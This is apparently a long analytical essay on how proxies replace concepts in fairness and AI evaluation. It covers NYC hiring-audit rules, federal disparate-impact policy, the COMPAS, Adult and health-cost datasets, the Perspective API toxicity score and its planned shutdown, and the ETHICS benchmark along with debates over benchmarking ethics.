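New York City has since made reporting the ratio compulsory. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an auditor has checked the tool for bias. The city's consumer and worker protection department (DCWP) set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Employers must publish annual audits that include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, according to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in a database of AI laws. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so the city kept the regulation's comparison rather than the majority-group version.

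A commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* warned that the law defines the impact ratio but not what would make an audit adequate. An auditor could satisfy the law without testing whether the tool predicts who will be good at the job. Narayanan criticizes such audits for omitting this test.

The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order intended to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) states that all agencies must give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional.

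The opinion's main argument, which resembles Goodhart's law, is that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear a lawsuit may make decisions by race to improve their numbers. The opinion gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that doing so was itself unlawful discrimination.

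The opinion also changes what a disparity is supposed to measure. In Griggs the Court looked at the consequences of a practice, whatever the employer's motive, so an unjustified gap was itself the wrong. The Office of Legal Counsel treats the gap as a clue that the employer may have discriminated on purpose. This makes the ratio a proxy for intent, and a weak one until the plaintiff has ruled out other explanations. A ratio of 0.75 can therefore support claims about two different constructs, and a developer who reads "disparate impact: 0.75" cannot tell which one the label refers to.

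The doctrine remains part of federal law because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its version of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The federal personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines through a rule that took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. If the EEOC carries out its plan, toolkits may go on suggesting a threshold that the agency no longer recognises, since the software does not depend on the regulation.

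### COMPAS

The history of COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, contains three substitutions. New arrests stood in for new crimes, equal error rates stood in for fairness, and the court records later became a general test set for algorithms that had little to do with courts.

The data came from ProPublica, the news organisation whose journalists criticised COMPAS in 2016. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they collected the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. Such records show new arrests, not new crimes, and some later papers dropped the distinction. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020) uses the recidivism records as "ground truth". *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes the task as predicting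 whether "a convicted criminal will reoffend", although the records concern defendants, who may not have been convicted. The writers may just have been careless with words, and two papers are weak evidence about the field.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also identified an ordinary mistake in the data. To know that someone avoided arrest for two years, an analyst needs two years of records after the COMPAS screening. ProPublica applied this requirement only to people who had not been rearrested. People screened too late for a full two years of follow-up therefore entered the data only if they had been rearrested, which made the rearrest rate too high. By 2019 this was perhaps the most widely used dataset in fairness research, yet researchers appeared to have used the files as they were.

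The mistake affects fairness metrics differently. Including too many rearrested people leaves the false positive rate unchanged, because that rate is calculated only from people with no new arrest. But it raises the share of people rated high-risk who are rearrested, which is the figure that Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, used in its defence. Researchers who only wanted a dataset for comparing algorithms had little reason to examine the records, where they might have noticed the mistake.

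Equal error rates became a stand-in for fairness during the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe. Chouldechova's equation, which shows why the two sides' standards conflict, can be derived by counting defendants. In a group of *N* defendants, *pN* are rearrested, and the score correctly rates *pN*(1 − FNR) of them as high risk. They are a share PPV of everyone rated high risk, so the number wrongly rated high risk is *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate.

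When a score has the same PPV and FNR in two groups, a difference of 10 percentage points in their rearrest rates can produce a difference of 13 points in their false positive rates. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4. In a group where half the people are rearrested, the false positive rate is 40%, as in the earlier example. In another group of 1,000 people, 40% are rearrested. The score correctly flags 240 of those 400 people. They are 60% of everyone flagged, so it also flags 160 of the 600 people who are not rearrested, a false positive rate of 27%.

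The use of arrests makes this comparison harder to interpret. When researchers apply the equation to these data, *p* is the rate of rearrest. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, *p* can differ between two groups that commit crimes at the same rate. Some "false positives" may also be people who committed another crime but were not caught. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* warns that an algorithm's true fairness may differ from its measured fairness for this reason, especially if the gap between what researchers want to measure and what they observe is larger for some groups. A developer who equalises error rates on the Broward data has equalised them for arrests and would need further evidence to claim the same for crime.

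Many researchers who used the COMPAS data were not studying criminal justice. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) uses it to test machine unlearning, a set of methods for making a model forget part of its training data. Its version has 7,215 records, while *Towards Fair and Explainable AI* uses 6,150 after preprocessing, so two results "on COMPAS" may be based on different sets of people.

Bao and colleagues objected to this practice in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), and *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises their objections. Besides the problems with using arrests as a label, they argued that defendants' recorded race may be wrong, that other variables carry racial bias, and that the process that decides whose outcomes appear in the data distorts the sample. They also worried that readers would take technical results on these data as advice about how courts should work. *Algorithmic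 Fairness Datasets* reports similar advice from 2021 not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, but credits the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness.

*Beyond Incompatibility* accepts the objections but still uses the COMPAS data, because it improves on a method whose inventors had tested it on them, and comparing the two methods requires the same data. It presents the result only as a technical comparison and repeats that reliable ground truth is missing. This is a reasonable decision for a single paper. It also shows that researchers can keep using a measure while understanding its limits, so continued use is poor evidence that they have forgotten what the data leave out.

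The data may not be a good test even of algorithms. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that each group's error rates varied widely between individual models trained on such data, depending on chance features of the training. Combining the predictions of many models produced a gap in false positive rates on COMPAS of only 1.8 to 3 percentage points, much smaller than many published papers report. Some methods may therefore have seemed to make a model fairer only because they were compared with one that was unusually unfair by chance. The name "COMPAS" is used for both the Broward records and Northpointe's score, but this result concerns models that researchers train on the records and does not vindicate the score.

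### The Adult dataset

The Adult dataset is further removed from any real decision. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi created it from 1994 US census data, and the University of California, Irvine (UCI) has offered it in a public collection since 1996. It describes 48,842 people by 14 characteristics, and the task is to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Fairness researchers adopted it because it includes sex and race. A method counts as fairer on Adult if, for example, it predicts high incomes for men and women at more similar rates.

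But nobody gains or loses anything from these predictions. A prediction of high income would help someone applying for a loan and might hurt someone applying for a subsidy, so it is unclear which errors a fair system should avoid. Researchers can still use such data to check that an algorithm does what its designers intended, but not to learn, from the data alone, whether it would treat anyone fairly.

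In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding and colleagues reconstructed a larger version of the dataset from census sources and examined the effect of the $50,000 threshold. In 1994 about 76% of people in the United States earned less than that, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A program that predicted a low income for everyone would therefore be more accurate for Black people and women than for the population as a whole. By that measure it would seem to favour them, but only because few of them earned more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues showed that the size of the measured unfairness changed with the threshold, so a conclusion about an algorithm could depend on a threshold chosen decades earlier for another purpose.

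Ding and colleagues offered replacements for Adult based on more recent census surveys, with tasks about employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house as well as income. The new data cover every state and several years, so researchers can test whether a method that works in one place or year works in another. The main income task kept the $50,000 threshold so that it could directly replace Adult, although inflation had made that sum worth much less. They also supplied other thresholds. The replacements fixed many faults in the data but left open whether predicting income is a good test of fairness.

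Researchers adopted the new data, but some kept using Adult. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* runs experiments on both. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, published two years after the replacement, uses the original and says it follows previous work in treating sex and race as the sensitive characteristics. Only a count of dataset use could show how many researchers switched.

### Health costs and health needs

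In health care, researchers found an algorithm that substituted cost for need, and they corrected it. American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Cost seemed a convenient proxy for need because sicker people generally cost more, but a patient who has trouble getting to a doctor, or whose doctor orders fewer tests, will cost less than an equally sick patient with better access. The algorithm learned this pattern and gave lower scores to Black patients than to white patients who were just as ill.

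*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites Obermeyer and colleagues' estimate that the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help could rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients near the cut-off with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill there. It is an estimate of how much the proxy had distorted the selection, not a result any hospital had achieved.

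Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original algorithm, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%. It changed the quantity being predicted and could leave the rest of the system largely as it was. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so its figures may not apply to other hospitals.

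*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional test of construct or predictive validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. This is true if the test checks only whether the algorithm predicts cost, or whether cost rises with illness in the whole population. But the argument is too pessimistic about validity testing in general. Obermeyer and colleagues tested convergent validity by comparing the score with other signs of illness, separately for Black and white patients, and found that the proxy failed when they looked at each group, although it passed on average.

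*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* later applied this lesson by asking whether the quantity a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, using health costs as its example. Answering that question requires evidence of need other than cost. Obermeyer and colleagues had such evidence because medical records contain diagnoses and test results as well as bills. People also broadly agree on what it means to be seriously ill. By contrast, researchers who use COMPAS have little evidence of crime apart from arrests and no agreed meaning of fairness.

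## How the Perspective API came to define toxicity

Researchers who measure toxicity can ask people to read a text and judge it, a check that users of the COMPAS data lack. From 2017 onwards, many relied on the Perspective API instead. Jigsaw built the service to help websites moderate comments, but researchers came to use its score as a definition of toxicity, and later to measure political incivility, hate speech and the safety of language models. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

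### What the score was meant to measure

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs the tool's history from interviews, documentation and public code. The project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. This helps explain why Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment mentions people leaving a discussion as well as rudeness.

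Under that definition, a comment has to meet both conditions. Friendly swearing between teammates is rude, but it isn't toxic if nobody would leave because of it. The crowdworkers who labelled the training data worked from a different instruction, which described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this wording requires only one of the conditions, so rudeness alone is enough.

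The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 comments are rude, 60 are likely to drive people away and 40 are both. The published definition, which requires both, covers 40 comments. The annotators' instruction, which requires either, covers 100 + 60 − 40 = 120, three times as many. A classifier that learned the labels perfectly would flag all 120, and 80 of them would not be toxic by the definition that Jigsaw gave its users.

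The annotators also had to guess whether a comment would make people leave the discussion. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on the platforms, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger reply trees. Both studies measured overall activity, so harassment may still drive out its targets while other people stay to watch. If the same comment repels some readers and attracts others, one number cannot describe its effect on all of them.

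Readers also disagree about what is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments drawn at random from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a comment toxic. Combining ratings into a single label hides these differences, and Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were.

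### How researchers used the score

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their survey by what the score was for.

| Use | Papers | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83 | A rival for other classifiers to beat |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 | Grades what models write, or flags offensive test prompts |
| Social science | 50 | Measures online discussion |
| Filtering of training data | 29 | Decides which text a model learns from |
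| Critique | 18 | The object of study |

In 140 of the papers (58%), Perspective was an instrument that produced or shaped the findings. This breakdown of how papers used Perspective is less reliable than the total number that used it. One author labelled every paper by hand. A language model used as a check matched 97.2% of the decisions about whether a paper used Perspective, but only 80.3% of those about how. The researchers then reviewed the disagreements and changed three labels. The total is probably too low, since they could not obtain 57 of the papers they looked for.

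The 83 baseline papers are limited evidence of how well Perspective worked. Many of them tested it on labels for something else, such as offensive language. Where the labels were for toxicity, they usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's own training data. A high score on such a test shows that the classifier learned the scheme, whether or not the scheme captures toxicity.

### From toxicity to incivility, hate speech and model safety

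Political incivility overlaps with toxicity, but a politician can be uncivil without using a rude word, for example by calling an opponent illegitimate. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of a month of three American news programmes. People saw significant differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective could not reliably distinguish the programmes. Its scores were especially noisy for speech that people rated as civil or borderline.

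Researchers continued to use toxicity scores to measure incivility. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) uses Perspective's definition as a single definition of "online toxicity and incivility", citing its extensive use in earlier studies. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) argues that people associate political incivility with rudeness, so a toxicity classifier should be able to detect it. It quotes Perspective's definition but uses a different classifier, Detoxify, so the definition had spread beyond the tool. The study chose its cut-off score, 0.82, by checking posts by hand. It reports that 47.1% of Democratic and 32.6% of Republican legislators posted "uncivil" content on Twitter.

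*Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) gives a better reason for the choice. It studies incivility because incivility makes people disengage, and Perspective's definition of toxicity mentions leaving a discussion. But this argument relies on the published definition, while the classifier was trained on labels in which rudeness counted as toxicity whether or not it would make anyone leave.

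Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin tested the substitution directly in 2025. Hartmann and colleagues report that they compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human coding of incivility, and that the best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, with recall, the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags:

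F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier would get an F1 score of 0.33 if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were right. It would score about the same if it found 90% of the uncivil tweets but only one in five of its flags was right. F1 tends to be low when the target is rare, so Perspective might score higher on a collection of heated arguments. But many studies of incivility examine politicians' tweets, and no cut-off would have solved the problem.

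Hate speech is also a different construct from toxicity, since it attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion and can be polite. Some researchers use Perspective's separate score for identity attacks and acknowledge that it is only a proxy for hate speech. Others use the toxicity score without mentioning the difference. Hartmann and colleagues consider this the worst practice. They cite tests in which classifiers labelled replies as hateful when the replies condemned hate speech, and in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

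The score seemed to take on a different meaning when researchers began using it on language models. *GLaM* (2021), which introduces a Google language model, restates the definition with the annotators' "or otherwise" and interprets a high score as a prediction that most people would judge the text toxic. Gehman and colleagues had likewise written in *RealToxicityPrompts* that the score was calibrated and could be read as a probability. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw had adjusted the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, and few real collections of text have that balance.

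Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. If *s* is the probability of toxicity in an evenly split dataset and *π* is the share of toxic text in the collection a researcher is studying, the probability that a text is toxic becomes

P = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive. If 2% of the texts in a collection are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has about a 16% probability of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5 has a 2% probability. This calculation assumes that the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, which is doubtful for machine-written text. It still shows why scoring above a cut-off of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a text is more likely toxic than not. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so abuse near the end of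 a long chatbot answer would not have affected the score.

### How the score changed while its name stayed the same

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, and researchers could not go back to an earlier version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings with scores from 2020 or earlier. In the new scores, from February 2023, about 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic openings, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

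Many of the changes were improvements. The old version gave a score of 0.87 to a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the new one gave it 0.01. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Some of the largest increases were for sentences with unusual compound swear words that the old version had missed. A moderator would welcome these corrections, but a researcher who compared a 2020 score with a 2023 score would be comparing results from two different measures that share a name.

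The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a set of benchmarks, ranked 37 models when Pozzobon and colleagues studied it. HELM's maintainers scored each model's output with the Perspective API when they added the model, and then kept that score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs, the share that counted as toxic changed for 13 models. This led to 24 changes in rank, because a model's rank also depends on the results of other models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while the least toxic models hardly moved. That a difference of 1.7 percentage points could move a model 12 places also suggests that many of the original ranks meant little.

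Old scores could also make a new method look better than it was. A paper on UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, compared its results with scores for rival methods taken from an earlier paper. A few months after publication, UDDIA's own average worst-case score had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods at the same time, UDDIA did worse relative to most of its rivals than the published scores had suggested. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained such a large drop.

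Researchers using the same classifier gave the name "toxicity" to different statistics. Gehman and colleagues had each model continue each prompt 25 times and reported the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, this was 48%. If every continuation had the same independent chance *q* of reaching the cut-off, then 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁵ = 0.48, and *q* is about 2.6%. HELM mainly reports the share of individual continuations that are toxic, so it could describe the same model as 2.6% toxic rather than 48%.

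### Circular evaluation

Perspective's errors were harder to notice when researchers used it at several stages of building a model. Gehman and colleagues used its scores to choose their sentences, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and then to label the prompts as toxic or non-toxic. Developers also use the scores to filter out toxic text, or to train a model further on text with low scores. Researchers then use Perspective again to score what the model writes.

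*RealToxicityPrompts* describes an experiment in which Perspective was used both to select the training data and to score the results. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents that Perspective had scored as non-toxic. For non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, as scored by Perspective, fell from 48% to 23%. Training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%. The training changed what the model wrote, but Perspective's scores do not measure whether people would have found the text less abusive by the same amount.

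To see why the amount could differ, suppose a model produces 1,000 texts before its developers filter the training data and 1,000 afterwards.

| Kind of text | Does the classifier flag it? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | Yes | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless text in African American English | Yes, wrongly | 20 | 5 |
| Veiled hate speech | No | 30 | 30 |

The classifier flags 60 texts before filtering and 15 afterwards, so measured toxicity falls by 75%, but the number of abusive texts falls from 70 to 40, or only 43%. The model has also lost most of its harmless African American English, and this loss contributes to the drop in measured toxicity. The classifier misses veiled hate speech both when it filters the texts and when it grades the results. A second classifier with different faults, or human readers, could reveal both problems.

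Parts of this example have happened. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that filtering with toxicity classifiers removes a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people, and they report that Google and DeepMind filtered training data with Perspective. Gehman and colleagues had warned in 2020 that such filtering could make models work less well for people who are not white. The review counts 29 papers on filtering and 61 on evaluation, but these figures do not show how often developers used Perspective for both on the same model, or how much the resulting scores misled anyone.

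The loop was only one reason for low scores. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from using a list of swear words and slurs, the chance of a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%. Perspective's scores therefore depended on more than the words on that list, although Gehman and colleagues thought it still relied too much on such words.

### The case for Perspective

Researchers had good reasons to adopt Perspective. It was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Without it, many would have had to use a weaker classifier or study far less text. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set that represents a single day on Twitter around the world, whereas most earlier test sets contained an unrealistic mix of posts. On this test set, Perspective also outperformed the academic models at finding hate speech in most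 languages, though all of them did very badly.

Jigsaw was also more open than most companies that sell or give away classifiers. It published descriptions of its models, advice on cut-offs and part of its annotation scheme, which let critics discover the gap between its definition of toxicity and its instructions to annotators. Its staff published early evidence that the classifier was biased against sentences that mention minority identities, added Wikipedia articles containing the relevant words to the training data, and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw studied how annotators' identities affect their labels. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness makes Perspective look worse than closed competitors whose faults nobody can examine.

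Some of the faults are faults only when the tool is used for research. A moderation tool has to change as people invent new slurs, but a measuring instrument should stay fixed or at least have numbered versions. Jigsaw also advised against letting the tool moderate comments without human review. But it encouraged academic use, so it shares some responsibility for providing an instrument that researchers could not hold constant. The defence justifies adopting Perspective much better than it justifies calling the score "incivility" without checking, since a free tool that outperforms its rivals may still be measuring something else.

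### What comes after Perspective

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. After December, nobody will be able to use the classifier to rescore old texts, as Pozzobon and colleagues did, or to score new ones.

Hartmann and colleagues therefore scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million texts. The archive contains identifiers, six scores for each text and the date of each query, but not the texts. Researchers can use it to compare a new classifier with Perspective as it was in 2026, but not to recover the version that produced a result in 2020. Hartmann and colleagues advise using the archive only for historical comparison.

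They also propose ten requirements for a successor. The first five in the table are technical and the rest concern governance.

| Requirement | What a successor should do | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Number every version and record how each result came about | Jigsaw retrained the model without notice |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Researchers stretched the score to other constructs |
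| Contextuality | Consider who is speaking, to whom, and what came before | It scored each text in isolation |
| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree | Scores assumed an even split of toxic and harmless text |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report it separately | Quality varied greatly between languages |
| Independence | Belong to no single company, and never grade models trained on its own labels | One company controlled it, and evaluation became circular |
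| Transparency | Publish the model, its training data and the annotation scheme | Outsiders could measure biases but not trace their causes |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and keep a record of disagreement | A single label hid disagreement |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the corrections | Systematic errors went unnoticed |
| Sustainability | Draw funds from several institutions | It closed when one company withdrew |

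Hartmann and colleagues count seven of the ten requirements as suitable for any shared measuring tool, including one for bias. Contextuality is specific to abusive language, while uncertainty and legitimacy matter only for concepts that people dispute. The requirements can also conflict. For example, a tool that considers the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation needs more personal data, some of it about people already targeted by abuse. Hartmann and colleagues have not tested the list on a working system or estimated what one would cost.

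The validity requirement most directly addresses the problem of measures replacing concepts, but it may not be enough. Gehman and colleagues described Perspective's faults clearly, and later papers still left them out. The independence requirement may be more effective, because a rule against grading models with the tool that labelled their training data would prevent circular evaluation even if nobody read the documentation.

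According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available replacement for Perspective meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirements. Detoxify is open and researchers can run it themselves, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. It covers only seven languages, and its developers warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which researchers can also download, take a written policy as part of their input, which makes the construct explicit, but each research team may write a different policy. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or downloadable classifiers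 with clear version numbers and calibrated scores.

Some researchers now write their own definition and have a general-purpose language model apply it. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 in May 2026 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. Under its published instructions, insults, contempt, profanity and attacks on an opponent's legitimacy are uncivil, but criticism of policies or performance is not. The researchers withheld each politician's name, party and country from the model, which reduces one source of bias but also removes context that a human reader might need. They recorded the exact version of the model. If OpenAI withdraws it, human coders or another model could still apply the same instructions to the same tweets.

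## Benchmarks for ethics, truthfulness and safety

Ethics, truthfulness and safety are much broader concepts than incivility, but researchers have built benchmarks for all three and use the scores to describe language models. Some later users of the best-known ethics and truthfulness benchmarks described them more broadly than the original papers did. Safety has no single founding benchmark, and many studies measure it by counting how often a model refuses harmful requests.

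### What the ETHICS dataset measures

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin write in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) that it is probably the most-cited dataset for testing the ethical capabilities of language models. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For example, a model has to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios in the part on well-being and identify character traits in the part on virtues.

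The labels came from crowdworkers and Reddit users. Hendrycks and colleagues removed scenarios on which people disagreed, and annotators in India later agreed with 93.9% of the labels they checked. This suggests that the remaining judgments are not specific to one country, but it is weaker evidence that people share a morality, because the researchers had already removed the scenarios most likely to divide them.

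The abstract describes a test of a model's "knowledge of basic concepts of morality", in which models "predict widespread moral judgments". This is a modest claim, since a person can know that most people condemn theft and still steal. But the paper's title refers to aligning AI with human values, and the dataset's name suggests that it covers ethics as a whole, so readers could interpret the test more broadly from the start.

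Later descriptions were often broader. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, described the tasks as a way to ensure that language-based agents can reason about normative principles. *EALM* (2023) collected ETHICS and two related datasets "to train and assess the ethical AI systems". The full title of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, calls it a test of "ethics understanding". "Reasoning" and "understanding" are only slightly stronger than "knowledge", but calling an AI system "ethical" implies that it should behave well.

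*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) goes further, stating that its own commonsense morality category concerns moral correctness rather than the moral beliefs people hold. The labels in ETHICS record those beliefs. These four descriptions show that the wording could shift, but not how often it did.

To find out what a high score means, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three parts based on moral theories. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the well-being pairs. A model that matched the philosophers' labels on every pair in the sample would score only 81%, and one that scored 95% would match the crowdworkers' labels on most of the disputed pairs. With a sample of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be between about 12% and 28%. It is also unclear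 whether philosophers are better than other people at judging which of two experiences is more pleasant.

Their other findings depend less on expertise. About 17% of the prompts on well-being and 8% of those on duties needed more context to have a right answer. Another 18% of the prompts on duties required no ethical reasoning, because recognizing what is physically impossible was enough to answer them.

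Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also argue that the dataset misrepresents the theories. ETHICS tests deontology, the family of theories centred on duty, by asking whether a model can apply moral rules. But rule utilitarians follow rules too. They differ from deontologists in choosing those rules by their consequences, and the prompts do not test this difference. Similarly, every major moral theory has room for virtues, so recognising a virtue does not make a model a virtue ethicist. Only hedonists, a subset of utilitarians, think that pleasure and pain are all that matter.

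Even a perfect test of moral theory might reveal little about behavior. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin cite a review of more than 1,000 psychology papers, which concluded that researchers had learned much more about how people think about morality than about how they behave. A high score on ETHICS is therefore good evidence that a model can predict uncontroversial moral judgments, but much weaker evidence that it would act on them.

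### Whether any benchmark could measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. They reason that a benchmark needs a ground truth, a correct answer to compare a model's output against. For an ethics benchmark, the correct answers would have to be moral facts, and researchers would have to be able to know them. Anyone who builds one therefore assumes moral realism, the view that claims like "murder is wrong" are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks.

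They next argue that researchers are not entitled to this assumption, because philosophers disagree about it. Emotivists think moral claims express feelings, so that "murder is wrong" is more like a cry of disapproval than a statement. Error theorists think moral claims are statements, but all false, because there are no objective values. If either view is right, there is no ground truth to compare a model with.

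LaCroix and Luccioni add that researchers are actually collecting opinions. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. A car that matched the average response would do what the players preferred, but concluding that it did the right thing would require deriving a claim about what ought to happen from a fact about what people say they want. Such dilemmas are also a poor source of correct answers, because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions.

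Their last premise applies even if moral realism is true. The world contains an unlimited number of situations, and no dataset can include all the rare ones. When the situation is unfamiliar, a chess program can at worst lose the game, but a medical robot or a weapon can do serious harm.

These premises don't quite establish that a benchmark is impossible. The disagreement among philosophers shows that researchers should not take moral realism for granted, but LaCroix and Luccioni do not argue that it is false. The point about rare situations applies to every test. A driving examiner cannot test a learner on every road, but the test still gives useful evidence of how the learner drives. The objection to dilemmas is weaker against ETHICS, which left out the cases people disagreed about. The premise that the data record opinions is the strongest, because it is true of ETHICS whichever theory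 of morality is correct.

The best reply to the argument is that a benchmark can test agreement with stated norms without settling whether the norms are right. Examiners at a nursing school can correctly mark students' answers about a professional code of ethics even if they think parts of the code are mistaken. A developer could test a model against the same code. The ground truth would be what the code requires, which people can look up, so an emotivist could accept the result as readily as a realist.

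In the 2025 version of their article, LaCroix and Luccioni consider a similar reply. Unicorns do not exist, but a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses, so perhaps a model can learn to classify actions even if there are no moral facts. They answer that the comparison works only where people agree, as they do on what unicorns look like. They grant that researchers could perhaps benchmark social conventions, but argue that conventions are a proxy for ethics and vary between groups.

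This leaves little disagreement about what researchers can measure. In 2022 LaCroix and Luccioni suggested that researchers say a model aligns with a given set of values in a given context, which is what a test of stated norms would show. They object to calling the result "ethics". They worry that a carmaker could advertise a high score on Moral Machine data as proof that its car was more ethical than a competitor's, and that buyers would trust the car more than they should.

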